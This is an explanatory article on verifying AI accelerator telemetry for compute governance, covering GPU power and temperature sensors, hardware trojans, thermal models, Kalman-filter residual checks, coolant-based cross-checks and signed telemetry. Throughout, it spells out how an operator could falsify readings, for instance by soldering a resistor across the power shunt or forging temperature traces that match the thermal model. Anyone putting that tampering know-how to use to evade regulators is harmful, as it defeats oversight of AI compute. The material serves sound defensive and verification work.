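# Detecting hardware trojans and tampered telemetry in AI accelerators for compute governance

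## What accelerator telemetry is and who might falsify it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The usual example is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). Like most modern processors, an accelerator measures its own power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use while it runs. These readings are its telemetry, and engineers first wanted them for purposes such as keeping chips from overheating and finding the ones about to fail. Compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the hardware it runs on, would also use these readings as evidence of what the hardware's owner is doing. An owner who is breaking a rule then has a motive to falsify them, and so may some of the people who design, build or inspect the chips. They could do it in software or with a hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to the circuitry.

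### Why a regulator would want readings from chips

Thresholds on training, the computation that produces an AI model, depend on telemetry more than any other rules do. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that such a rule works only if the regulator can tell when training is happening. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement, which Rahman and Tajdari discuss, would monitor, restrict or forbid training above certain thresholds but leave inference, the running of a finished model, alone. Such an agreement would require more from telemetry, because inspectors would have to tell training from inference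 on chips in another country's data centres.

Export controls depend more on where chips are and who uses them. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, under a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data-centre operator that has already installed chips of the kinds the rule covers can still need a licence before it lets a Chinese-headquartered company use a significant amount of their computing power. The proposed Chip Security Act would add location verification for advanced chips and require their makers to report suspected diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the bill in early December 2026 for inclusion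 in the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Power and temperature readings are less useful for rules of this kind because they show that a chip is busy, and perhaps what kind of work it is doing, but cannot show who the work is for.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying computing workloads, verifying chip location and anti-tamper hardware as open problems.

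### What a data-centre GPU reports

NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate the data-centre market, provides their readings through a software library called NVML. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes it as an interface for monitoring and managing GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari built their monitoring on nine of its counters, read once a second. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the GPU's work.

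| Counter | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | % | Share of recent time in which the GPU was running any program |
| Memory utilisation | % | Share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | MB | Memory that programs have reserved |
| Power draw | W | Electrical power of the GPU and the circuitry around it, including memory |
| Temperature | °C | Heat of the chip |
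| Core clock | MHz | Speed of the units that do the arithmetic |
| Memory clock | MHz | Speed of the GPU's memory |
| PCIe traffic sent | MB/s | Data leaving the GPU over PCIe, its link to the rest of the server |
| PCIe traffic received | MB/s | Data arriving over the same link |

Rahman and Tajdari describe all nine metrics as physical or electrical measurements, but only power and temperature come from sensors. Memory used is a bookkeeping entry. On Linux, NVIDIA's *Device Queries* defines it as the sum of the memory allotted to active programs. The traffic counters cover only 20 milliseconds at each query, so a monitor that reads them once a second catches about a fiftieth of the traffic. The distinction between sensor readings and bookkeeping matters because electricity and heat leave traces outside the chip, in cables and cooling air, while a bookkeeping entry may leave none.

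Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several GPUs apart to find out how the power reading arises. Current from the power cables passes through a shunt resistor, a component of very low and precisely known resistance, on its way to the chip. By Ohm's law the current produces a small voltage across the resistor. A monitoring circuit measures that voltage, and the board works out the power from it:

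power = supply voltage × (voltage across the shunt ÷ resistance of the shunt)

The gaming card that Yang and colleagues photographed has 5-milliohm shunt resistors. A current of 12.5 amperes through one of them produces 62.5 millivolts, which corresponds to 150 watts at a 12-volt supply. Someone can falsify this reading by soldering an equal resistor in parallel with the shunt. Half the current then bypasses the shunt, but the board still divides the voltage by the old resistance, so it reports half the true power. Overclocking enthusiasts already short the shunts on their own cards to get past the power limit.

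Even an untouched power sensor is imprecise. Yang and colleagues compared its output with an external meter and found an error of about 5 per cent of the reading, or about 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gives a flat 5 watts. They also found that on the A100 and H100, two of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the sensor samples only a quarter of the running time, so changes in power during the other three quarters don't affect the reading. Newer drivers offer instantaneous values in place of averages, but according to *PowerSensor3* (2025) these refresh only about ten times a second.

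Temperature sensors sit on the chip itself. *Temperature measurement in the Intel Core Duo Processor* (Rotem, Hermerding and colleagues, 2007) describes a classic design. The voltage across a diode changes with its temperature, and an analog-to-digital converter turns that voltage into a number. Diodes vary slightly from one to the next, so the maker calibrates each sensor during testing. The processor merges the values from several sensors into one, the temperature of the hottest spot. It needs several because the hottest spot moves with the workload. The paper reports differences of as much as 10 °C between a single diode and the hottest point. The Core Duo is a two-decade-old laptop processor, but complex chips still carry many sensors spread over the die, and the tolerances are still loose. *A 0.6V-1.8V Compact Temperature Sensor with 0.24°C Resolution* (2022) gives 8 °C of absolute error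 and 3 °C of relative error as a typical requirement for multi-core chips.

### The path of a temperature reading

A GPU's temperature reading of 70 °C must pass through many intermediaries to reach a regulator in another city.

A reading starts as a voltage. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern sensor into a transducer (here the diode), an amplifier, a filter and an analog-to-digital converter. Tampering with the analog parts changes the value before it is digitized, so every later stage passes on a false reading even if it works correctly. Tampering with the stored calibration has much the same effect.

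The temperature reading then travels across the chip to the circuits that manage heat. *MATTER* (2024) describes a trojan that leaves the sensors alone and alters the reading at this interface, and *HeatSense* (2025) deals with trojans whose changes to thermal readings closely resemble natural variation. The attacker in this literature is usually a saboteur who wants the chip to slow down needlessly or wear out early, whereas an operator hiding a training run wants a busy chip to look idle. Tampering this early is risky for that operator. On Rotem and colleagues' processor, the same sensors drive the emergency circuits that slow the chip at its maximum temperature and cut the power if it keeps heating, so making a hot chip look cool at the source might also keep those circuits from triggering. It would be safer to falsify only the copy of the reading that goes to the regulator.

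That copy goes to firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. Many recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small control processor, the GPU System Processor, which takes over initialisation and management tasks from the driver, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that this processor communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver. The driver runs with high privileges on the server's ordinary processor, so the reading is now on a computer that the operator controls. NVIDIA signs its firmware, so changing it should require either a flaw or a signing key. Tampering from the host is much easier. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device, and that even the H100 has no sealed log for checking them later.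 Confidential computing, the encrypted mode that protects a customer's data from the host, may not help, because it may leave a GPU's power-management components unprotected, as *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) warns.

The reading passes from the driver through NVML to a monitoring program and then over a network. NVIDIA now offers a commercial service that works this way, Fleet Intelligence, to owners and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. A program on each server streams power, temperature and other readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The newest generations of GPU also produce an attestation, a signed statement that proves the GPU's identity and that its firmware and configuration are intact. NVIDIA describes no such signature on the temperature and power readings themselves. An operator could therefore run genuine firmware, pass the attestation, and replace the monitoring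 program with one that sends false readings. Anybody in control of the network could substitute another machine's readings or replay old ones. Signed telemetry is the proposed remedy. Somebody could also alter the regulator's own software, which receives the readings.

Telemetry can also leave a server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration that most servers contain. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* documentation describes software that collects power and performance telemetry from the company's DGX servers this way. Comparing this telemetry with the driver's might expose a doctored driver, but it would not expose a doctored sensor if both sets of readings come from that sensor. The operator also has possession of the management controller.

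### Trojans that alter readings, trojans that alter computation, and plain false data

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger, which activates the malicious circuit, and a payload, which is what the circuit then does. Until the trigger fires, the chip behaves normally and passes its tests. Wang and colleagues give a random 1,024-bit input as an example of an ideal trigger. There are 2^1024 possible inputs of that length, so no tester will find the right one by chance.

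Their own trojan, which they built into the analog circuitry of 14 sensors of six physical kinds, alters readings. Physical signals such as sound or laser light trigger it, so the attacker needs no access to the software. Depending on the design, the payload holds the output at a fixed false value, replaces it with a changing signal of the attacker's choice, or permanently disables the sensor. The triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time on average. The changing signal is the useful one for hiding computation, since a constant temperature reading would itself look odd.

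A trojan can also corrupt an accelerator's computation without falsifying its telemetry. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) inserted such a trojan into neural-network accelerators on a small programmable chip, through the compiler that generates the circuit. A counter triggers the trojan at the Nth input, or at every Nth input, and the payload then changes the network's output scores just before the step that picks the answer. In the most severe version, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 92.96 to 10.12 per cent. The compiler's check missed the trojan because it runs a single input and then resets the circuit, so the count never gets high enough. Power stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean design's 1.64 watts, a difference of about half a per cent. The power readings were accurate, so a regulator who looked only for false readings would have missed the trojan.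 Whether any test can find such a circuit in a chip the size of a data-centre GPU is a separate question.

Software can inject false data without a malicious circuit, and this is the only one of these attacks with a well-known commercial case. In 2024, attackers seeking rewards tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to io.net, a network that pays people for lending out their GPUs, according to its chief executive's account in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Those attackers exaggerated how much hardware they had, whereas an operator evading a rule would want to understate its use. Both deceptions rely on a remote party accepting what software reports about hardware.

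### Who might do it, and what each of them controls

The weakest adversary is a cloud tenant, a customer who rents GPU time and wants to hide training from the cloud provider. In Rahman and Tajdari's threat model, the tenant controls the programs that run on the GPU but not the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides a server among customers) or the hardware. The tenant therefore cannot change the telemetry readings and can only change the workload or split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a part below the threshold.

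The operator owns or runs the chips and faces an outside verifier, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector. The operator controls all the software on the host and has physical possession of the machines, so it can tamper with the hardware, using tools such as soldering irons and shunt resistors, as well as forge data. Rahman and Tajdari exclude most of these attacks by assuming a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to the chip for verification, that stops the operator from disabling the counters, altering their values or injecting synthetic ones. The assumption is reasonable for their question, but it means their results address disguised work and not forged readings.

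A supply-chain insider acts earlier than the operator. Wang and colleagues list a malicious engineer at the design stage, an untrusted foundry (the factory that makes the chip), and an assembler or maintenance worker who swaps components on the finished board. Ahmed and colleagues add anyone who controls part of the design software. Insiders can reach parts of the hardware that the operator cannot, including the sensor circuit, but they have to choose the payload long before anybody knows which readings will matter, and they need a way to set off the trigger later. The insider may be working for the operator, but it is just as possible that the operator is the victim, for instance of a foreign government that wants the operator's chips to fail or to report violations that never took place.

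The last group is insiders at the institutions that everyone else has to trust. An employee of the chip maker with access to signing keys could approve false firmware or let a forged reading pass as genuine. An employee of the verifier could give the operator the detection software, making the operator a white-box evader, one who knows exactly how the detector works. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario and test a version of it. In a footnote, they mention a worse scenario that they do not test, in which an infiltrator replaces the regulator's classifier with a compromised copy and also tampers with the monitored hardware.

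Monfared and colleagues classify the same threats by which machine is untrusted rather than by who the attacker is. In their hardest case, neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. In the milder cases, either the GPU is still untrusted but the host is secure or has a protected enclave for running the measurements, or the host and GPU share a secure channel that the vendor supports. An operator acting alone mostly compromises the host, while a supply-chain insider mostly compromises the GPU. If they work together, a verifier faces roughly the hardest case.

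### False readings, disguised work and silence

Monitoring can fail in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The readings can be false, as when the chip is at 80 °C but the regulator's screen shows 50 °C. This failure can be addressed by redundant sensors, by consistency checks that test whether several readings could all be true at once, and by any protection for the path just described.

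A tenant can also disguise the work without falsifying the readings. Mixing training with enough inference may produce accurate telemetry that looks like inference. Better sensors and stronger signatures would only confirm that the readings are accurate, so detecting the training depends on how well workload classification holds up against people trying to defeat it.

A chip can also report nothing. NVIDIA's fleet monitoring software is opt-in, as the company stressed when it announced it, so an operator can decline to install it. Smuggled chips are a harder problem, because a verifier can't check telemetry from a chip it doesn't know about. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable. Finding such chips takes sales records, customs work or instruments that can detect a data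 centre from outside.

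## How temperature and power readings check each other

Almost all the electricity a processor draws turns into heat, which has to leave through the cooling system, so a GPU that draws more power gets hotter by a predictable amount. If the operator falsifies either the power or the temperature reading and leaves the other alone, the two will no longer be consistent. Proposals for verifying AI chips differ on whether to rely on protected readings from the chip, timed tests of an untrusted chip, or instruments outside it. This check is useful to all of them because it needs only a power figure, a temperature figure and some knowledge of the cooling.

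### The thermal model

The simplest model treats the chip as a single lump of material at one temperature. Electrical power heats the lump and the coolant carries the heat away:

C dT/dt = P − (T − Tc)/R

- T is the temperature of the chip and Tc the temperature of the coolant (water or air), both in °C.
- P is the power that turns into heat, in watts.
- R is the thermal resistance between chip and coolant, in °C per watt. It is the number of degrees by which the chip must exceed the coolant to push out one watt.
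- C is the heat capacity, in joules per °C, the energy it takes to warm the chip and the metal attached to it by one degree.
- dT/dt is the rate at which the chip's temperature changes, in °C per second.

The equation follows from the conservation of energy. Heat coming in minus heat going out is the heat that stays, and the heat that stays raises the temperature. Under a steady load the temperature eventually stops changing, the left side becomes zero, and the equation reduces to

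T = Tc + R × P

At constant power, the chip's temperature closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to its steady level every R × C seconds, where R is its thermal resistance and C is its heat capacity. Engineers call this period the time constant.

A verifier would approximate P with the power reading of the whole board, as does *ETCInfer* (2026), which describes a scheduler for AI data centres. According to that paper, the GPU die, the silicon that does the computing, draws 80 to 85 per cent of the board's power in compute-heavy work, and memory draws most of the rest. The approximation matters little while the die's share stays steady, because fitting R to measurements compensates for it, but it introduces an error when the work shifts from arithmetic to memory.

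The model fits real GPUs well. Abera and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, fitted an equation of this form to telemetry from two older NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the V100 and A100, while they ran language models. The fitted coefficients imply a thermal resistance of about 0.04 °C per watt and a time constant of about 25 seconds. The fit also needed a constant term, worth about 17 °C at steady load, that the simple physics does not include. On data not used for fitting, the typical error was 1.5 °C. *TAPAS* (2025), a study of cloud data centres with tens of thousands of A100 and H100 GPUs, reports an average error below 1 °C for one GPU, using only its load and the temperature of the air entering the server. The data were ten-minute averages, which smooth out much of the variation.

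A thermal model that fits one GPU may not fit its neighbour. In the *TAPAS* data, eight A100s running the same work in the same server differed by up to 10 °C. Across more than 3,000 busy GPUs in one data centre, the range was over 20 °C. Some chips sit behind components that block airflow, and manufacturing makes each chip slightly different. A verifier therefore needs a value of thermal resistance (R) for each chip, rather than one for the product.

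### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative round values and do not describe a particular GPU. A chip draws 700 watts, its thermal resistance is 0.05 °C per watt, and its cooling water is at 30 °C. The resistance is a plausible one for liquid cooling. Bizo (2025), in *Integrated cold plates will help realize free cooling*, puts a modern cold plate (the metal block through which the water runs) at around 0.02 °C per watt, and the chip's lid and the layers of thermal paste add to that. The chip settles at

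30 + 0.05 × 700 = 65 °C

Suppose the operator halves the power reading to 350 watts, perhaps by soldering an equal resistor across the shunt, but leaves the temperature reading alone. The verifier puts 350 watts into the equation and predicts 30 + 0.05 × 350 = 47.5 °C, but the temperature sensor reads 65 °C. The residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, is 17.5 °C, far more than sensor error could explain. The verifier can also solve the equation for power, and (65 − 30) ÷ 0.05 gives the true 700 watts.

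Smaller false reports are harder to detect. If the temperature reading is uncertain by 3 °C, the relative error that designers of multi-core chips typically tolerate, the verifier cannot distinguish power figures within 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 watts of each other. The operator could report 640 watts undetected. Errors in the rest of the model add to this uncertainty. Each degree of error in the coolant temperature hides another 20 watts, and a 10 per cent error in R moves the prediction by 3.5 °C, equivalent to 70 watts. A verifier who used one value of R for every chip of the same type might be off by 10 °C, the difference *TAPAS* found within a single server, which would hide 200 watts.

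The power sensor has its own error, about 35 watts at this load if it resembles the ones that Yang and colleagues measured. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the 5 per cent accuracy stated in the NVML reference covers only Fermi and Kepler GPUs, which predate Pascal. A verifier would have to measure the error on current chips with an external meter.

The share of a chip's power that an operator can hide equals the temperature uncertainty divided by the chip's temperature rise above its coolant. Here the share is 3 ÷ 35, or about 9 per cent. It does not change much for more powerful chips. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform has a thermal design power of up to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, according to Electronics360, and such a chip needs a lower thermal resistance to avoid overheating. With an assumed resistance of 0.025 °C per watt, it would run 57.5 °C above its coolant, and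 an uncertainty of 3 °C would hide 120 watts, or about 5 per cent. Better cooling of the same chip weakens the check because it reduces the temperature rise the verifier uses. Bizo describes efforts to improve cooling, for example by removing the chip's lid, which could allow coolant 5 to 10 °C warmer.

Temperature also responds slowly. With a time constant of 25 seconds, a chip that drops from 700 to 100 watts for one second cools by only about 1.2 °C, well within the uncertainty. The check therefore constrains average power over tens of seconds and cannot confirm the details of a power trace. The slow response is useful, however, if an operator times bursts of work to fall in the gaps that Yang and colleagues found in the power sampling of the A100 and H100. Those bursts still heat the chip, leaving it too hot for its reported power.

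### When both readings are false

An operator who understands the check will falsify both readings. In the example, the operator would report 47.5 °C along with the 350 watts. The verifier would then predict 47.5 °C from the false power reading and get a residual of zero, even though the chip is at 65 °C and drawing twice the reported power.

A fluctuating load doesn't make the readings much harder to fake. The operator can invent a power trace, calculate the matching temperatures with the thermal equation, add a little noise and report the result. This requires knowing R and C, which the operator can measure without opening the machine. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did so for liquid-cooled GPUs in *HeatCache*. They recorded power and temperature while holding each GPU at idle, then at high power, then at low power, and chose the resistances and heat capacities that best reproduced the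 temperature curve. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that electricity networks have the same weakness, because false readings consistent with the model pass a test based on residuals.

The operator could also make the equation balance by falsifying the coolant temperature or R. It could leave the temperature at 65 °C, report 350 watts, and claim that the coolant is at 47.5 °C. That would look odd, since Bizo gives 40 °C as the typical limit for coolant supplied to GPU racks. Claiming that the thermal paste has aged and R is now 0.1 °C per watt would be less conspicuous, because thermal models do drift. Lu and colleagues expect theirs to need occasional recalibration after ageing or maintenance.

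An operator can defeat this check by tampering with the shunt before the verifier measures R. If the chip warms by 35 °C while the reported power is 350 watts, the verifier calculates R as 0.1 °C per watt, and the false power readings match the temperature from then on. The check can therefore only detect tampering that began after a calibration with accurate readings, unless the verifier calibrates with its own power meter.

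An independent measurement of the coolant exposes the lie that the two matching readings concealed. Water that passes over the chip warms by an amount that depends on the heat it picks up:

heat (W) = flow (kg/s) × 4,186 × rise in water temperature (°C)

where 4,186 is the number of joules needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. One litre a minute is about 0.0167 kilograms a second, so each degree of warming corresponds to about 70 watts. At 700 watts the water warms by about 10 °C. At 350 watts it would warm by 5 °C. If the verifier has a flow meter and two thermometers on the pipes and they show 10 °C, about 350 watts are missing from the operator's account.

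| Readings | Reported power | Reported temperature | Predicted temperature | Residual | Predicted warming of water | Measured warming of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 700 W | 65 °C | 65 °C | 0 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| Power false | 350 W | 65 °C | 47.5 °C | 17.5 °C | 5 °C | 10 °C |
| Power and temperature false | 350 W | 47.5 °C | 47.5 °C | 0 °C | 5 °C | 10 °C |

The flow in this example, about 1.4 litres a minute per kilowatt, is within the industry reference range of 1.2 to 1.5 that Bizo reports. But the coolant does not pick up all the heat. CoolIT (2025), a cold-plate maker, tested one of its plates at about 4,000 watts and found that the water captured 93.4 per cent of the heat at the lowest flow and 97.3 per cent at the highest. On a 700-watt chip, the same shares would leave between 19 and 46 watts unaccounted for. An error of half a degree in the measured warming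 adds another 35 watts. Dense servers also often send the same water through two or more cold plates in turn, so a meter at the ends of the loop measures the chips' combined heat and cannot show which chip's readings are false.

The coolant measurement is thus no more precise than the chip's own sensors, but it is useful because the operator cannot alter it. An operator who could also rewrite the water temperatures would report a warming of 5 °C, and all three figures would agree again. A power measurement taken outside the chip can serve the same purpose. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), for example, describes using a coil to measure the current flowing into a GPU. How many readings must be free of tampering for the check to work depends on what the operator controls, and adding more sensors that the operator also controls does not help.

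### From one temperature to many

A real chip is hotter in some places than in others. Engineers deal with this by dividing it into regions, or nodes, each with its own temperature and heat capacity. Heat flows between neighbouring nodes through thermal resistances, just as current flows between points in an electrical circuit, with temperature in the role of voltage. Each node obeys the same energy balance as before:

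Cᵢ dTᵢ/dt = Pᵢ − Σⱼ (Tᵢ − Tⱼ)/Rᵢⱼ

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, one of which may be the coolant. A computer solves these equations in small time steps, and for that purpose engineers write them all together as

T[k] = A T[k−1] + B P[k−1]

T[k] is now the list of all node temperatures at step k, relative to the coolant temperature, and P[k−1] is the list of node powers during the previous step. A and B are matrices of fixed numbers. A describes how heat already in the chip spreads and drains away during one step, and B describes how much each watt of new heat warms each node.

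With a single node, A and B are plain numbers. A equals e^(−Δt/RC) and B equals R × (1 − A), where Δt is the length of the step. If the chip in the worked example has a time constant, RC, of 25 seconds and the steps last one second, A is about 0.961 and B about 0.00196. Each second the chip loses 3.9 per cent of its temperature excess over the coolant, and 700 watts adds 1.37 °C. At 35 °C above the coolant, the loss and the gain are equal, so the chip stays at 65 °C.

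Lu and colleagues model a liquid-cooled GPU as four nodes, with room air as the boundary: the silicon, the package with its cold plate, the coolant and the radiator. Chip designers use hundreds of nodes. A finer model makes forgery harder in principle, because each false temperature has to agree with the temperatures of neighbouring nodes. But the NVML counters that Rahman and Tajdari used include one power figure and one temperature for each GPU, so a verifier using a finer model would need the chip maker to expose more sensors.

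### The Kalman filter and what its residuals reveal

Comparing a single prediction with a single reading wastes information, because a small discrepancy that persists across readings means more than a large one that disappears. The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It repeats the same three steps for each new reading.

It begins with a prediction. The filter takes its last estimate of the temperature and uses the thermal model to work out what the temperature should be now, given the power. It then compares the prediction with the sensor reading, and the difference is the residual. Finally it corrects the estimate by moving it part of the way from the prediction towards the reading. For one node, with temperatures again measured from the coolant's:

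prediction[k] = A × estimate[k−1] + B × P[k−1]

residual[k] = reading[k] − prediction[k]

estimate[k] = prediction[k] + K × residual[k]

K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the filter gives the sensor reading relative to the model's prediction. It equals U ÷ (U + N), where U is the variance (the average squared error) of the prediction and N is the variance of the sensor's noise. A noisier sensor therefore has a smaller gain. If the prediction is 65 °C, the reading 66 °C and the gain 0.1, the new estimate is 65.1 °C. The filter recalculates U at every step, but when the noise levels stay constant, U and K soon settle to constant values.

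When the model is right, the residuals are noise. They are positive as often as negative, and each is unrelated to the one before, because the filter has already used everything in the earlier readings that could help predict the next one.

If the operator of the 700-watt chip begins to report 350 watts while the temperature readings stay true, the residuals grow slowly. With a gain of 0.1, the first is only 0.7 °C, the next is 1.3 °C, and they level off at about 5 °C. They never reach the 17.5 °C of the simple comparison because each correction pulls the estimate back towards the true temperature. Any one of the early residuals could pass for sensor noise, but the fact that they are all positive stands out. To detect this pattern, the verifier multiplies each residual by the one before it and averages the products. Unrelated residuals give positive and negative products that cancel, while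 residuals that stay near 5 °C give an average near 25.

If successive residuals are correlated, something has changed that the model does not include. Engineers knew this long before anyone applied it to chips. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers statistical tests on the residuals of filters, and Krishnan (1981), in *Fault detection by adaptive nonlinear filtering*, describes how a filter loses track of a system after a fault and its residuals stop being random. A false power reading, a failing pump, a clogged cold plate and an active trojan could all produce the same run of positive residuals, so someone would have to inspect the machine to find the cause.

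### Temperature tracking as a trojan detector

In *Temperature Tracking* (2013), Forte, Bao and Srivastava described an early version of this method for chips. They wanted to catch hardware trojans in the field after factory tests had missed them. In one example, a dormant trojan in a small serial-communication circuit changed the circuit's power by 3 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between chips. Once triggered, the trojan blocked all transmission and the power fell by 40 per cent. Power sensors spread across a chip would be expensive, but many chips already contain thermal sensors, and a change in power changes the temperature.

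As P, their filter uses the average power that each region should draw, not the chip's measured power. The designer obtains these averages by simulating a trojan-free version of the design, called the golden reference. When a trojan activates and changes the real power, the temperatures depart from the filter's predictions and the residuals become correlated. A telemetry verifier would do the same calculation with the reported power in place of the expected power. Correlated residuals would then point to a false report instead of a hidden circuit.

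The full scheme has three phases. In the design phase, engineers work out the expected power and place the sensors where they capture the most temperature variation across the chip. In the test phase, they calibrate each finished chip to account for manufacturing differences. In the third phase, the filter runs for as long as the chip is in use.

Forte and colleagues simulated the scheme on five trojans from a public benchmark collection. They divided each circuit into 320 regions and tried 4, 16 and 32 sensors. The detector averaged the products of successive residuals over the last 50 steps and raised an alarm if the average stayed above a threshold for more than ten steps in a row. For each trojan, they ran 100 trials with the trojan active and 100 with it dormant, each with new random sensor noise.

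| Benchmark | What the trojan does when active | Change in total power | Trials in which the filter found it (4, 16, 32 sensors) | Average time to detection, 32 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS232-T900 | Blocks transmission from a serial port | −40.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.6 ms |
| s38417-T300 | Leaks an internal signal through an oscillator | +54.3% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 2.2 ms |
| BasicRSA-T200 | Permanently disables encryption | −28.4% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 5.2 ms |
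| MC8051-T600 | Disables jump instructions in a microcontroller | −72.2% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 24 ms |
| MC8051-T300 | Blocks incoming messages to a microcontroller | −1.5% | 1%, 3%, 7% | 10 ms, in the few trials with an alarm |

The filter found four of the trojans every time and raised no false alarms on them, even with four sensors. It almost never found the trojan that changed power by 1.5 per cent. The alarms it did raise for that trojan, including the 7 per cent in the table, were noise, because it raised them at the same rates (1, 3 and 7 per cent) when the trojan was dormant.

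Forte and colleagues also tried a simpler detector without a Kalman filter, in which each sensor compares its reading with a fixed threshold and the majority decides. It found the same four trojans as the Kalman filter and missed the same one. With four sensors, it raised false alarms in 45 to 79 per cent of trials where those four trojans were dormant, and with 16 or more sensors it raised none. It works only once the chip's temperature is stable, whereas the Kalman filter also works while the chip is warming up.

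These results are encouraging for large changes in power but provide little evidence about small ones. The weakest of the four trojans the filter caught changed power by 28 per cent, or about 200 watts on a 700-watt accelerator. The simple subtraction in the worked example would also catch a change that large. A change of 1.5 per cent would be about 10 watts and would shift the temperature by about half a degree. The accelerator trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built changed power by even less.

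Detection was also easier in the simulation than it would be in a data centre. Forte and colleagues left out fabrication variation, the small physical differences between chips of the same design, and so skipped the calibration phase. They generated the "real" temperatures with the same type of thermal model that the filter used for its predictions, so the filter's physics was guaranteed to be right. The 100 trials differed only in their sensor noise, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3 °C. The 10 °C differences between GPUs in a single server are much larger, which suggests that most of the difficulty on real hardware would lie in the calibration they skipped. Detection would also be slower, because a monitor that reads NVML once a second needs 50 seconds to collect 50 residuals.

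The 2013 filter also ignored leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off. Leakage grows exponentially with temperature, and the extra current heats the chip further, so a model without it can underestimate how hot the chip is. *Leakage-aware Kalman filter for accurate temperature tracking* describes one remedy, the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the exponential curve with a straight line that touches it at the current temperature. Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2015) adopted this filter for trojan detection in *Temperature Tracking*. A telemetry verifier needs it less, because leakage current passes through the shunt like any other current and an untampered board power reading already includes it.

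Forte's group has since moved to other sensors. The University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection & Prevention* page lists no temperature-tracking papers published after 2015, and several of the group's detectors from 2023 onwards sense the running chip's electromagnetic field instead.

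## The case for protecting the chip's own readings

The thermal check fails when the operator can rewrite every reading before the verifier sees it. Signed telemetry would prevent this. The chip would sign each reading with a key that never leaves the hardware, before any software the operator controls could alter it. The operator could still withhold readings but could no longer make them up.

### Why measure inside the chip

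Every data-centre GPU already has the sensors, and reading them takes very little computing power. NVIDIA's monitoring program should use less than 1 per cent of a server's processor time, according to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide. Nine four-byte counters, read once a second on 100,000 GPUs, produce only 3.6 megabytes of data a second, about as much as one high-quality video stream.

The readings also reveal little about a customer's work. Power and temperature show how hard a chip is working, and perhaps whether it is training a model, but they do not contain the model or its data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that giving a monitor access to more of the chip raises the risk of leaks and gives attackers more to target. They leave open whether performance counters would be enough to classify workloads or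 whether the monitor would also need access to the GPU's memory. They also cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s design from the US National Security Agency that let the government listen to calls and was never widely adopted, partly because of privacy concerns. A monitor limited to power and temperature should be easier to accept.

Signing also makes cheating much more work. One altered program can falsify the unsigned readings of every GPU in a data centre, but to falsify signed readings the operator has to alter the boards, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has at least 100,000 shunts. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a system meant only for verification has to make sure nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, but does not have to stop physical tampering.

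Signatures and consistency checks strengthen each other. To pass a consistency check, an operator who falsifies the power reading also has to falsify the temperature to match. In software, that takes a line of code. But if the chip signs both readings, the operator has to, for every chip, solder a resistor onto the board and interfere with a sensor inside the silicon.

### From the sensor to the verifier

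The first protection is secure boot, which lets a device run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so the operator cannot install a version that halves the power reading. Some devices add rollback protection, which refuses any release older than a version number held in secure memory. This prevents the operator from reinstalling an old, properly signed release with a known flaw. Neither measure protects against an undiscovered flaw in the current release or false firmware signed with the manufacturer's stolen key. Secure boot on the GPU also does not protect the driver and the monitoring program, which run on the host.

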